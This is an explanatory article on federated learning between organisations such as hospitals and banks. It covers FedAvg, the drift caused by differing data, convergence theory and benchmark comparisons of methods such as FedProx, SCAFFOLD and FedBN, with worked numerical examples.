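# Federated learning between organisations that cannot pool their data

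## What is federated learning between organisations?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on records held by several parties without copying the records to one place. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server combines the results into a better model and sends it back for another round of training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which applied it to mobile phones. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted it because they want to learn from one another's records but cannot or will not share them.

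An organisation that keeps its own data and takes part in the joint training is a *silo*. The central server is the *coordinator*.

### Why organisations do not pool their records

One organisation often has too few cases to train an accurate model. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cancer in the United States, where there were over two million new cases in 2025. California had more than any other state, but still only a tenth of the total. For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital with enough patients.

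Law is usually the first obstacle to copying all the data into one database. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health records in a specially protected category, and the American HIPAA law restricts how hospitals disclose them. Both make studies across several centres harder, as Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*. Federated learning reduces this problem but does not remove it. A hospital that keeps its records on its own systems generally remains their "controller", the party legally responsible for how they are used. A coordinator that helps decide the purpose of the training may become a joint controller, according to Jacquemin (2026) in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

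Other barriers are commercial. Five drug companies jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on proprietary data while keeping company secrets, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Even when secrecy is not at stake, a bank with a lot of data has a reason to hold back, because contributing it may improve the fraud detection of a rival that contributes little. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes this free-rider problem as especially relevant between organisations. A central database also needs many separate agreements, concentrates the computing costs and gives an attacker a single place to break into.

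Pooling the data may still be the better choice where it is possible. Ellrott and colleagues note that if an event occurs only once or twice at each site, federated training cannot combine those cases into one larger set.

### Models, weights and gradients

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. For example, a very small model with a single weight, w, might predict a patient's days in hospital as w times a severity score. Training means looking for the value of w that makes the predictions least wrong on past records. Wrongness is usually measured by the *loss*, an average of the errors over those records.

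The *gradient* is the slope of the loss: it gives the direction in which the loss rises as the weight grows, and how steeply. A training step moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If w is 2.0, the gradient is −4 and η is 0.1, the step changes the weight to 2.0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 2.4. A neural network is trained the same way, but with far more weights. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had about 1.66 million weights, each with its own entry in the gradient.

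### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, from the same 2016 paper, is federated averaging, or *FedAvg*. It proceeds in *rounds*. Between organisations, where every silo normally takes part each time, a round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current weights w to every silo.
2. Each silo k starts from w and runs a number of training steps on its own n_k records. It ends with its own weights, w_k.
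3. Each silo sends the coordinator an *update*. This may be the new weights w_k or the change w_k − w. In variants with a single training step per round, it may be the gradient.
4. The coordinator averages the silos' models, counting each in proportion to its records:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

where n is the number of records across all silos. The new w opens the next round, and the process continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

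Suppose three hospitals use the one-weight model above, and the coordinator has sent out w = 2.0.

| Hospital | Records (n_k) | Share (n_k/n) | Weight after local training (w_k) | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| B | 600 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| C | 400 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1.0 | | 2.37 |

The new joint weight is 2.37. A plain average would give 2.43, because it would count every hospital equally regardless of size. If the hospitals send changes instead (+0.4, −0.1 and +1.0), the weighted average change is +0.37, which gives the same joint weight.

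The reason for weighting by records becomes clear if each silo takes only one training step, using all its data. The average is then

Σ (n_k/n)(w − η g_k) = w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k

where g_k is silo k's gradient. The last sum is exactly the gradient over all 2,000 records, so the coordinator ends up with the same weight as if it had held the records itself. The catch is that every step costs a full exchange of messages. FedAvg saves messages by letting each silo take many steps before the averaging. McMahan and colleagues tested this on the digits, with 100 simulated phones holding 600 images each. With one step per round, the network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy; with 1,200 steps per round, it needed 18.

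When silos train locally for a long stretch, the result no longer exactly matches training on all the records. Each silo's model moves towards the solution that best suits its own data, an effect called *drift*. The average of several good neural networks may also not be good. McMahan and colleagues showed this by averaging pairs of digit-reading networks. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Every silo therefore loads the same w at the start of each round.

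The effect of drift depends on how similar the silos' data are. Data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) across silos when each silo's records look like a random draw from one common population. The loss at any one silo then equals, on average, the loss over all the silos' data. Data are *non-IID* when the distribution differs between silos, for instance because one hospital treats older patients or uses a different scanner. In the digit experiment, the saving in rounds shrank from 35-fold to about threefold when most phones held only two of the ten digits.

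### A few organisations with the same columns

Researchers use "cross-silo" for training between organisations and "cross-device" for training across phones and similar devices. The algorithm is much the same, but the conditions differ. Avent and colleagues put the typical cross-silo group at 2 to 100 participants and the cross-device population at up to ten billion. Only a fraction of the phones are reachable at any moment, 5% or more of those in a round may drop out, and a given phone will probably take part only once. Organisations are almost always online, the coordinator can identify each one, and each can keep information between rounds. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that organisations can more easily connect to one another directly.

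Federated learning on phones has recently become less like federated learning between organisations. Google now trains models for its Android keyboard on encrypted data that phones upload to protected hardware on its servers, so the phones no longer compute gradients, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Applying results from phones to hospitals therefore requires some care. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. Few of them named communication as a major difficulty, although much of the research aims to reduce it.

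The choice of algorithm also depends on how the data is divided between the organisations. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) give two examples in *Federated Machine Learning*. Two regional banks record the same things about different customers, so their tables have the same columns but different rows. Training across them is called "horizontal" federated learning, and FedAvg applies directly. A bank and an online shop in the same city have many customers in common, but the bank records their income and credit while the shop records their purchases. Training across them is called "vertical" federated learning. It needs another kind of algorithm, in which the parties first match up their customers and then exchange intermediate results. Each party ends up with only its own part of the model.

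Everything that follows concerns small groups of organisations, from about 2 to 50, whose records have the same columns.

### Who might misbehave

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that participants must still trust the server to some degree, even though their records stay with them. The European Union's data protection guidance, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), cautions against assuming that the updates are anonymous data. Each security claim in this field holds only against a particular kind of adversary, and five kinds recur.

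| Adversary | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious coordinator | Every update and every version of the joint model | Follows the protocol, but tries to learn about the records from what it receives |
| Malicious coordinator | The same | Can also send out altered models or combine the updates wrongly |
| Malicious silo | Each joint model it receives, and its own data | Can train on false records or send an altered update |
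| Colluding silos | Everything that any of them sees | Can coordinate their altered updates, or combine their knowledge against another silo |
| Outsider | The finished model or its answers, and any messages it intercepts | Can search these for traces of the training data, or tamper with messages that lack protection |

Yang and colleagues write that horizontal systems typically assume honest silos and an honest-but-curious coordinator, which is the mildest case. That is a strong assumption for a group of competitors, and having few participants makes it riskier. Avent and colleagues observe that an adversary who controls one client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous effect among organisations, where it can also attack in every round. In the example above, hospital A alone supplies half of the average.

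Members of a small group can also more easily collude to work out what another member sent. Suppose hospitals A and B share what they know after the round. They know the joint weight (2.37), their own contributions (1.20 and 0.57) and the record counts. They can therefore calculate the weight that hospital C sent to the coordinator: (2.37 − 1.20 − 0.57) / 0.2 = 3.0. Outsiders are often less of a worry than they are with phones, since many consortia release the finished model only to their own members. Some designs have no coordinator, but the silos must then exchange their models with each other.

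### The two baselines

A federated model's accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to two baselines. *Pooled training* uses all the data in one place, so comparing against it shows how much accuracy the organisations lose by keeping their records apart. In *local-only training*, each organisation trains a model on its own data, and this comparison shows how much they gain by cooperating. Yang and colleagues include the comparison with pooled training in their definition, where a federated method has "δ-accuracy loss" if its accuracy differs from that of the pooled model by less than δ. But a method with a small δ would still be pointless if each organisation could train an equally accurate model alone.

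*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* shows how a comparison with local-only models can change whether federated learning looks worthwhile. The study used five intensive-care databases to predict which patients would come off a ventilator successfully. It scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Pooled training scored 0.81 and federated training averaged 0.74, a loss that might seem acceptable in exchange for privacy. But local-only models averaged 0.77, with scores from 0.68 to 0.84, so on this measure the average database gained nothing from federation. The gap between pooled and federated training is less certain, because the pooled score comes from one merged test set and the federated score is an average over sites.

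Local-only results also need to be reported separately for each silo. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, compared federated with local-only models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated learning raised the same kind of score by an average of 0.06 for a small neural network and only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, so a large hospital that relied on the average would expect too much.

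Many reports give only one of the two baselines. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran an experiment with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. The federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift did not publish a score for a model trained on pooled data with that result, so we can't tell how much fraud detection the institutions gave up by keeping their data separate.

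Pooled training is a reference point for judging federated models, but a federated model can score higher. In a German project on tissue images, *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, the federated model scored 0.754 and the pooled model 0.719 on a measure of overlap between the region the model marks and the correct one. The researchers suggest that averaging models from three different sites may have curbed overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn the quirks of its training data, but they offer this only as one possible explanation because the cohort was so small.

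## What goes wrong when the organisations' data differ?

When the silos' data differ, FedAvg often needs more rounds and can produce a worse model than training on pooled data would. How much worse depends on the kind of difference and on how long each silo trains between exchanges. In most experiments, the accuracy loss is small until the differences become extreme.

### The kinds of difference

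Each record has features, such as a scan or the details of a payment, and a label, the outcome the model should predict. The organisations' data can differ in four main ways.

| Kind | What differs between silos | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | How common each outcome is | A cancer centre sees far more tumours than a district hospital |
| Feature skew | What the inputs look like | Two hospitals use different scanners, or enter the same operation under different codes |
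| Quantity skew | The number of records | A national bank has a hundred times as many customers as a regional one |
| Same features, different outcomes | The label that goes with a given input | One bank marks every disputed payment as fraud, another only the cases its investigators confirm |

*Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) also distinguishes the case where the same label comes with different features. For instance, pneumonia in a children's hospital may look different on an X-ray from pneumonia in adults.

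Label skew arises when hospitals specialise in rare conditions or see a narrow range of patients, according to *FedAgain* (2026), a paper on identifying kidney stones. Hospitals' data often differ in several ways at once. The retinal images in *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026), for example, came from hospitals in different regions, with different imaging devices, patients and clinical protocols.

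Conflicting labels are the hardest problem. If two banks label identical payments differently, no single model can be right for both, and pooling the records would not help. Quantity skew seems to be the mildest problem. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which quantity skew did not hurt performance, probably because each organisation's records were still a fair sample of the whole.

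### Drift in a two-silo example

Two silos with equal numbers of records are enough to show how drift changes the result. They train a model with a single weight, w. Silo A's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Silo B's loss is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10 and curves four times as sharply. The gradients are w and 4(w − 10). The joint loss is the average of the two, so its lowest point is where the gradients cancel:

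w + 4(w − 10) = 0, which gives w = 8

The joint optimum lies closer to 10 because silo B's loss rises faster as w moves away from its own best value.

Now let the silos run FedAvg with a learning rate of 0.1. Each local step at silo A turns w into w − 0.1w = 0.9w. Each step at silo B multiplies the distance from 10 by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. After E local steps, silo A has 0.9^E w and silo B has 10 + 0.6^E (w − 10). The coordinator averages them:

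new w = ½ [0.9^E w + 10 + 0.6^E (w − 10)]

Training settles at the fixed point, where the new w equals the old one. Solving for w gives

w = 10 (1 − 0.6^E) / [(1 − 0.9^E) + (1 − 0.6^E)]

With one local step this is 10 × 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 8, the correct answer. With ten steps it is 10 × 0.994 / (0.651 + 0.994) = 6.04. As E grows, both powers shrink to zero and the result approaches 10 × 1/2 = 5, the average of the two silos' own optima.

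| Local steps per round | Where FedAvg settles | Joint loss there | Rounds to get within 0.01 of that point, starting from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 20.0 | 24 |
| 2 | 7.71 | 20.1 | 13 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 21.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 24.8 | 4 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 31.3 | 1 |

More local work therefore saves a lot of communication, but training ends at the wrong answer. If both silos start at the correct answer, 8, one step takes silo A to 7.2 and silo B to 8.8, so the average is still 8. After ten steps, silo A is at 2.79 and silo B is at 9.99, so the average is 6.39. Silo B's steeper loss gave it more influence in the first step, but that influence disappears once it gets close to its own optimum.

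The error, a shift from 8 to 6.04, cuts silo A's loss from 32 to 18 but raises silo B's from 8 to 31. At the true joint optimum of 8, silo A does much worse than it would alone. A better training algorithm cannot remove this gap, because it comes from sharing one model.

In this example the error needs a difference in curvature as well as in the optima. If silo B's loss were ½(w − 10)², the joint optimum would be 5 and FedAvg would settle there for any number of local steps. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, proved a general version. For a model with one weight and equally weighted silos, their approximation of the error is

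η(E − 1)/2 × the average over silos of (c_k − c) g_k / c

where c_k is silo k's curvature, c is the average curvature and g_k is silo k's gradient at the joint optimum. For the two silos above this comes to −0.24 for every local step after the first. It predicts 7.76 for two steps, close to the exact 7.71. They also found a second, smaller-scale complication: when silos train on random batches of records, FedAvg can be biased even if all the silos have the same data distribution.

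A smaller learning rate reduces the error, but the extra local steps then no longer save any rounds. With ten local steps and a rate of 0.01, FedAvg settles at 7.78, but it needs 28 rounds to get within 0.01 of that point. One step per round at the original rate needed only 24 rounds and ended at exactly 8. *SCAFFOLD* (2019), which introduced a correction for drift, makes the general point that drift forces FedAvg to use much smaller steps, which slow it down.

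Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, proved that for quadratic losses, like the two above, local training amounts to gradient descent on a different "surrogate" loss. The surrogate is easier to minimise, but its minimum is slightly away from that of the original loss. On this view, when FedAvg misses the optimum it is trading accuracy for speed rather than failing, and the number of local steps and the learning rate control the trade-off. Their proof covers only quadratic losses, but they saw the same trade-off in experiments with more complicated ones.

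### What convergence theory proves

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* that FedAvg can still reach the joint optimum when data differ, provided that the learning rate shrinks during training. Their theorem assumes that each silo's loss is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means a bowl whose curvature stays between two positive limits. It also assumes that the size and randomness of the gradients are limited. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets the curvature conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

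Under these conditions, the gap between the loss that FedAvg reaches and the best possible joint loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by T, the number of training steps at each silo. The constant grows with the difference between silos, which Li and colleagues measure as

Γ = F* − Σ (n_k/n) F_k*

Here F* is the lowest joint loss and F_k* is the lowest loss silo k could reach alone. In the two-silo example, Γ is 20 − 0 = 20. With IID data, Γ goes to zero as the number of records grows.

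The constant also contains a term in (E − 1)², so the bound gets worse when silos train for too long between exchanges. As E increases, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy first falls and then rises. Li and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on data split among simulated devices. They saw this pattern when the devices held very unequal amounts of data, but not when each device held an equal number of handwritten digits, and they could not explain the difference.

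They also showed that the shrinking learning rate is necessary. They constructed a linear regression problem on which FedAvg, with E > 1 local steps and a small fixed rate η, ends up at a distance from the optimum at least proportional to η(E − 1). The two-silo example behaves the same way.

Later work asks when local steps are worth taking at all. The natural alternative is mini-batch SGD, in which each silo computes the same number of gradients without moving its weights, and the coordinator uses their average for one step. The answer depends on how one measures the difference between silos. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, compare three measures:

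- **Gradients at the joint optimum (ζ\*).** This is the typical size of the silos' gradients at the best joint weights. In the example it is 8.
- **Gradients everywhere (ζ).** This is a limit on the gap between the silos' gradients and the joint gradient at any weights whatsoever. In the example the gap is |20 − 1.5w|, which has no limit.
- **Curvature (τ).** This limits how much the silos' curvatures differ from the average. In the example the curvatures are 1 and 4 and the average is 2.5, so τ is 1.5.

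Many earlier proofs assumed a finite ζ. For quadratic losses that forces every silo to have the same curvature, so those proofs say nothing about the two-silo example. A limit on ζ\* alone is too weak, because local training then has no guaranteed advantage over mini-batch SGD, however small ζ\* is. Patel and colleagues proved that local training does have an advantage if ζ\* and τ are both small enough. Their result holds for convex losses in general, without a minimum curvature. If the gradients contain no random noise, the remaining error after R rounds is at most a constant times

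L D²/(E R) + (L τ²)^(1/3) D²/R^(2/3) + (L ζ\*² D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)

where L is the largest curvature at any silo and D limits how far the optimum is from the starting point. Only the first term shrinks as the silos take more local steps. The other two come from differences between silos, and only more rounds reduce them. For mini-batch SGD the corresponding error is L D²/R, which falls faster with R than those two terms do. The proven advantage of local training is therefore greatest when the silos are similar and can afford few rounds.

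### Why the bounds can be too pessimistic

These guarantees are worst-case, so they have to cover the most awkward set of silos that fits the assumptions. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that real tasks are often much easier than the worst case. Older proofs add up the size of each silo's drift, although drifts in opposite directions cancel when the coordinator averages the models. The important quantity is how far the average moves if every silo starts training from the joint optimum. In the two-silo example with ten steps, silo A moves by −5.21 and silo B by +1.99, so the average moves by −1.61. With one step, they move by −0.8 and +0.8, so the average does not move.

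Wang and colleagues constructed a case where the cancellation becomes complete. Every client's labels depend on its features through the same linear rule, with random errors, but the features differ between clients. As the number of clients grows, FedAvg converges to the correct rule even if the gradients differ enormously. The researchers also measured the average movement on two datasets naturally divided by person, one of handwriting and one of posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, where the task was to predict the next word. The average movement stayed close to zero on both. At some points in training on the handwriting data, the older type of bound was about ten times too large.

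Small groups have two reasons to be careful with this result. First, cancellation works best with many participants. In the constructed case, averaging over M clients reduces the drift by a factor of about √M, which is 32 for a thousand phones but only 2.2 for five hospitals. Hospitals may still do well, because each usually holds far more records than a phone, which also reduces the random part of the drift. Second, the constructed case assumes that the same features lead to the same outcomes everywhere, so banks that define fraud differently cannot rely on it.

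### The 55-point drop

Label skew is usually far less damaging than one early experiment suggested. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) divided three ten-class datasets equally among ten simulated clients. The datasets contained handwritten digits, small colour photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and spoken keywords. FedAvg roughly matched pooled training when each client received a random mix, but when each client received only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on the digits, 51 on the photographs and 55 on the keywords.

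A client whose data contains only one class can get a very low loss by always giving the same answer, without learning anything about the features. In medicine, this would be like one hospital having only pneumonia patients, another only patients with broken ribs, and so on. With two classes per client, the largest drops were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the skew gradually. They measured it by adding up, over the ten classes, the gap between each class's share of a client's data and its share of the full dataset. When each client has only one class, the total is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, the largest value possible here.

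| Label difference | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy (%) | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Photographs, accuracy (%) | 81 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 69 | 44 |
| Keywords, accuracy (%) | 85 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 76 | 45 |

More than half of the damage on every dataset came between 1.62 and 1.8. Five passes over the local data per round did about as much harm as one, which is surprising given the two-silo example. Perhaps one pass was enough for a client to learn its only class.

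### Artificial splits and natural differences

Jimenez, Solans and colleagues note in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) that few public datasets come already divided between real organisations. Researchers therefore usually take an ordinary dataset and split it themselves. The crudest method gives each client a fixed number of classes. A more adjustable one uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes drawing a set of shares for each class and dividing that class's records among the clients accordingly.

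A parameter, usually written α, controls how uneven the shares are. With α = 100, a typical draw might give three hospitals 34%, 31% and 35% of the tumour images. With α = 0.1, it might give them 97%, 3% and almost none. A low α means strong skew, and a very high one means nearly IID data.

Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, used such splits with 30 clients. They measured the label differences by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, pooled training scored 70.5%. FedAvg scored 66% at a distance of 0, 63% at 0.5, 59% at 0.75 and 43% at 0.9. Over the same range, FedAvg went from needing 5 rounds to reach 90% of its best accuracy to needing 15. As in the 2018 experiment, accuracy fell most steeply at the extreme end, where α was about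 0.03.

Other kinds of skew did less harm in the same study. When unaltered records were distributed so that the features differed between clients, FedAvg lost less than two points on each of four datasets. Adding different amounts of random noise at each client had larger effects on tables of data. On heart measurements, FedAvg fell from 58% to 29%, but pooled training also fell from 64% to 29%, so the drop was mostly due to the damaged data rather than to federated training. On a dataset of forest types, however, FedAvg fell to 50% and pooled training only to 69%. Neither procedure is much like a change of scanner, so the small losses offer limited reassurance to hospitals with different equipment. Quantity skew lowered FedAvg's score by about four points on the forest data and raised it by six on the heart data.

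Dirichlet label splits leave out much of what differs between real organisations. They vary how many tumours each hospital has, but the tumour images at every site are still drawn at random from the same collection. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, real federated datasets probably contain a mixture of skews, and describing them is an important open problem. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that handwritten digits are so simple and evenly balanced that success on them can overstate how well a method will work on harder images.

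Recent comparisons with naturally divided data show that artificial splits can exaggerate some differences between clients and understate others. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) tested a method that gives each client records that are close together in a feature space. On two image collections, including the handwriting separated by writer, this produced much larger feature differences than the natural division. On Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of skin images from several medical centres, the artificial split again produced larger feature differences than those between the real centres, but smaller label differences.

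## Which training methods cope best with differing data?

No method is best everywhere. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for FedAvg. These improve results in some settings and worsen them in others, and the gains are often no larger than those from tuning FedAvg itself. Some are designed to train one joint model despite drift. Others train a separate model for each silo or group of similar silos.

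### Correcting the joint model

FedProx changes what each silo minimises during local training. Under FedAvg, silo k minimises its own loss, F_k(w). FedProx adds a penalty for moving away from w_t, the joint model that the coordinator sent out:

F_k(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

The last factor is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights, and μ sets the strength of the pull. The method is FedAvg when μ = 0, and the silos' weights hardly change when μ is very large.

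Take the two-silo example again, where silo A's loss is lowest at 0, silo B's at 10 and the joint loss at 8. Suppose each silo trains until it has fully minimised its loss plus the penalty. Silo A ends at μw_t/(1 + μ) and silo B at (40 + μw_t)/(4 + μ). Training settles where the average of the two equals w_t:

w = 40(1 + μ)/(8 + 5μ)

This gives 5 for FedAvg, 6.15 for μ = 1 and 7.59 for μ = 10. FedProx gets closer to 8 as μ grows but never reaches it.

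SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step instead. Silo k keeps an estimate c_k of its own gradient, and the coordinator keeps the average of these estimates, c. A local step becomes

w ← w − η (g_k(w) − c_k + c)

where g_k(w) is the silo's gradient. The difference c_k − c estimates how far the silo's gradient departs from the joint one, so subtracting it removes the drift. At w = 8, silo A's gradient is 8 and silo B's is −8, so c is 0. Silo A's corrected gradient is 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, and silo B's is also 0. Neither silo moves, however many local steps it takes, and SCAFFOLD has its fixed point at exactly 8.

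The table compares the methods when each silo trains to completion in every round. SCAFFOLD's estimates start at zero, and each round uses the gradients from the start of the previous round.

| Method | Where it settles | Joint loss there | Rounds to get within 0.01 of that point, from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5.00 | 31.3 | 1 |
| FedProx, μ = 1 | 6.15 | 24.3 | 7 |
| FedProx, μ = 10 | 7.59 | 20.2 | 32 |
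| FedProx, μ = 100 | 7.95 | 20.0 | 273 |
| SCAFFOLD | 8.00 | 20.0 | 23 |

FedAvg with a single local step per round reached 8 in 24 rounds, so here FedProx with μ = 10 is slower and less accurate than the simplest method. SCAFFOLD does better with a moderate amount of local training. With ten steps per round and a learning rate of 0.1, it gets within 0.01 of 8 in 11 rounds. But these gradients contain no random noise, and in real training c_k is only a rough estimate.

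FedNova deals with silos that take different numbers of steps. If one bank has ten times as many records as another and both make one pass through their data, the larger bank takes ten times as many steps, and its model usually changes more. FedAvg also gives that model ten times the weight. FedNova divides each silo's change by the number of steps it took before averaging, then rescales the result. When all silos take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg, so it would not help in the two-silo example.

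FedAdam, FedYogi and FedAdagrad change how the coordinator updates the shared model, but not how the organisations train locally. The coordinator treats the average change as a gradient and adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of past changes.

### Keeping part of the model local

FedBN is for silos whose inputs look different. Each silo keeps its own batch normalisation layers, and the coordinator averages only the rest of the network. These layers, which many neural networks contain, subtract a typical value from the numbers passing through and divide by their typical spread. Suppose the average brightness of the images is 100 at one hospital and 160 at another. Subtracting a shared average of 130 would centre one hospital's images on −30 and the other's on +30, whereas subtracting each hospital's own average centres both sets on 0.

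Averaging batch normalisation layers can make training less stable. In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) trained two image networks and found that the one with batch normalisation was less stable, although the final accuracies were usually close.

FedPer and FedRep keep a larger part local. The silos share the lower layers of the network, which turn a record into features, but each silo has its own final layers, which turn those features into a prediction. FedPer trains both parts together, while FedRep trains the final layers first and then the shared layers, keeping the other part fixed each time. In both methods, the coordinator receives only the shared layers.

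Ditto gives each silo a second, complete model, v_k. The silos train the joint model w as usual, and silo k also minimises

F_k(v_k) + (λ/2) ‖v_k − w‖²

The formula resembles FedProx's, but v_k never leaves the silo. Setting λ to 0 gives local-only training, and a very large λ gives the joint model.

Clustered methods train one joint model per group of similar silos. In one common version, the coordinator sends out several models, and each silo trains the one with the lowest loss on its own records. The coordinator then averages the updates within each group. Other versions group the silos by how similar their updates are.

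| Method | Communication compared with FedAvg | What must be stored | What needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | Same | A copy of the last joint model, during local training | μ |
| SCAFFOLD | About double | c_k at each silo, c at the coordinator | Little beyond FedAvg's settings |
| FedNova | One extra number per silo | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| FedAdam and similar | Same | Running averages at the coordinator | The coordinator's learning rate |
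| FedBN | Slightly less | Each silo's normalisation layers | Nothing extra |
| FedPer, FedRep | Less | Each silo's final layers | Where to split the network |
| Ditto | Same | A second model at each silo, which also needs training | λ |
| Clustering | Up to one model per group sent to each silo | One model per group | The number of groups |

For most consortia, tuning matters more than doubling the messages. Li, Diao and colleagues warn that FedProx has almost no effect if μ is too small and converges slowly if it is too large. Each value tried requires another training run across all the organisations.

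SCAFFOLD also needs parties to take part regularly. When only 10 of 100 simulated parties took part in each round, it performed badly in every setting, probably because its estimates were out of date. Organisations that are nearly always online should mostly avoid this problem.

### What the comparisons found

NIID-Bench, from the same 2021 paper, is the oldest of three broad comparisons. It tests four methods on nine public datasets, mostly split artificially among ten parties. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs.

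| How the data were divided | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (IID) | 70.4 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Uneven classes (Dirichlet, 0.5) | 68.2 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Two classes per party | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| One class per party | 10.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Different amounts of noise | 68.9 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| Unequal numbers of records | 72.0 | 71.2 | 62.4 | 10.0 |

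SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by 1.6 points when the classes were uneven, but also by 1.1 points on the random division, where there was little drift to correct. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. FedNova did no better than that when the parties had unequal numbers of records, which is one of the situations it was designed for. SCAFFOLD did little better than guessing on photographs of house numbers, scoring 11% against FedAvg's 88%.

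FedProx performed best most often when labels or record counts differed. However, Li, Diao and colleagues tried four values of its parameter μ and reported the best result, which gave FedProx more chances to score well. They concluded that no method was best in all settings, and that the specialised methods clearly outperformed FedAvg in only a few.

These divisions were artificial. For *FLamby*, Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues (2022) assembled seven healthcare datasets that already came from different hospitals, regions or scanners, with two to six silos each. They compared FedAvg with FedProx, SCAFFOLD, the three adaptive methods and "cyclic" training, in which one model passes from silo to silo. They tuned the underlying model on pooled data, which a real consortium could not do, and then tuned each federated method's settings.

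The results depended more on the dataset than on the method:

- **Breast cancer survival and heart disease.** Some federated methods matched or beat pooled training. Both datasets are small tables, and the models were linear.
- **Kidney tumours and skin lesions.** Some federated methods beat local-only training, but none reached the pooled score.
- **Breast tissue slides, lung scans and brain scans.** Federated training showed no benefit over local-only training. On the lung scans, several methods failed to converge at all.

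Where a federated method beat pooled training, FedAdam and related methods did best. FedAvg was the best federated method only on the breast tissue and brain scans, but Ogier du Terrail and colleagues considered it competitive. Cyclic training was consistently worse than the rest. The researchers limited the number of rounds to match the training that the pooled model needed, which may have stopped some methods too early.

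In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026) present MobenFL, the most recent comparison, which covers 20 methods and 22 medical imaging datasets. They divided each dataset among five simulated clients, once evenly and once with labels distributed unevenly (Dirichlet parameter 0.5). The uneven split lowered average accuracy on brain scans from 69% to 51%, but made no significant difference on images of the retina or abdominal organs.

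| Images | Method | Even division (%) | Uneven division (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | FedAvg | 70.1 | 55.7 |
| | HarmoFL | 73.2 | 55.9 |
| | SplitFed | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Blood cells | FedAvg | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| | FedProx | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| | FedBN | 92.2 | 70.5 |

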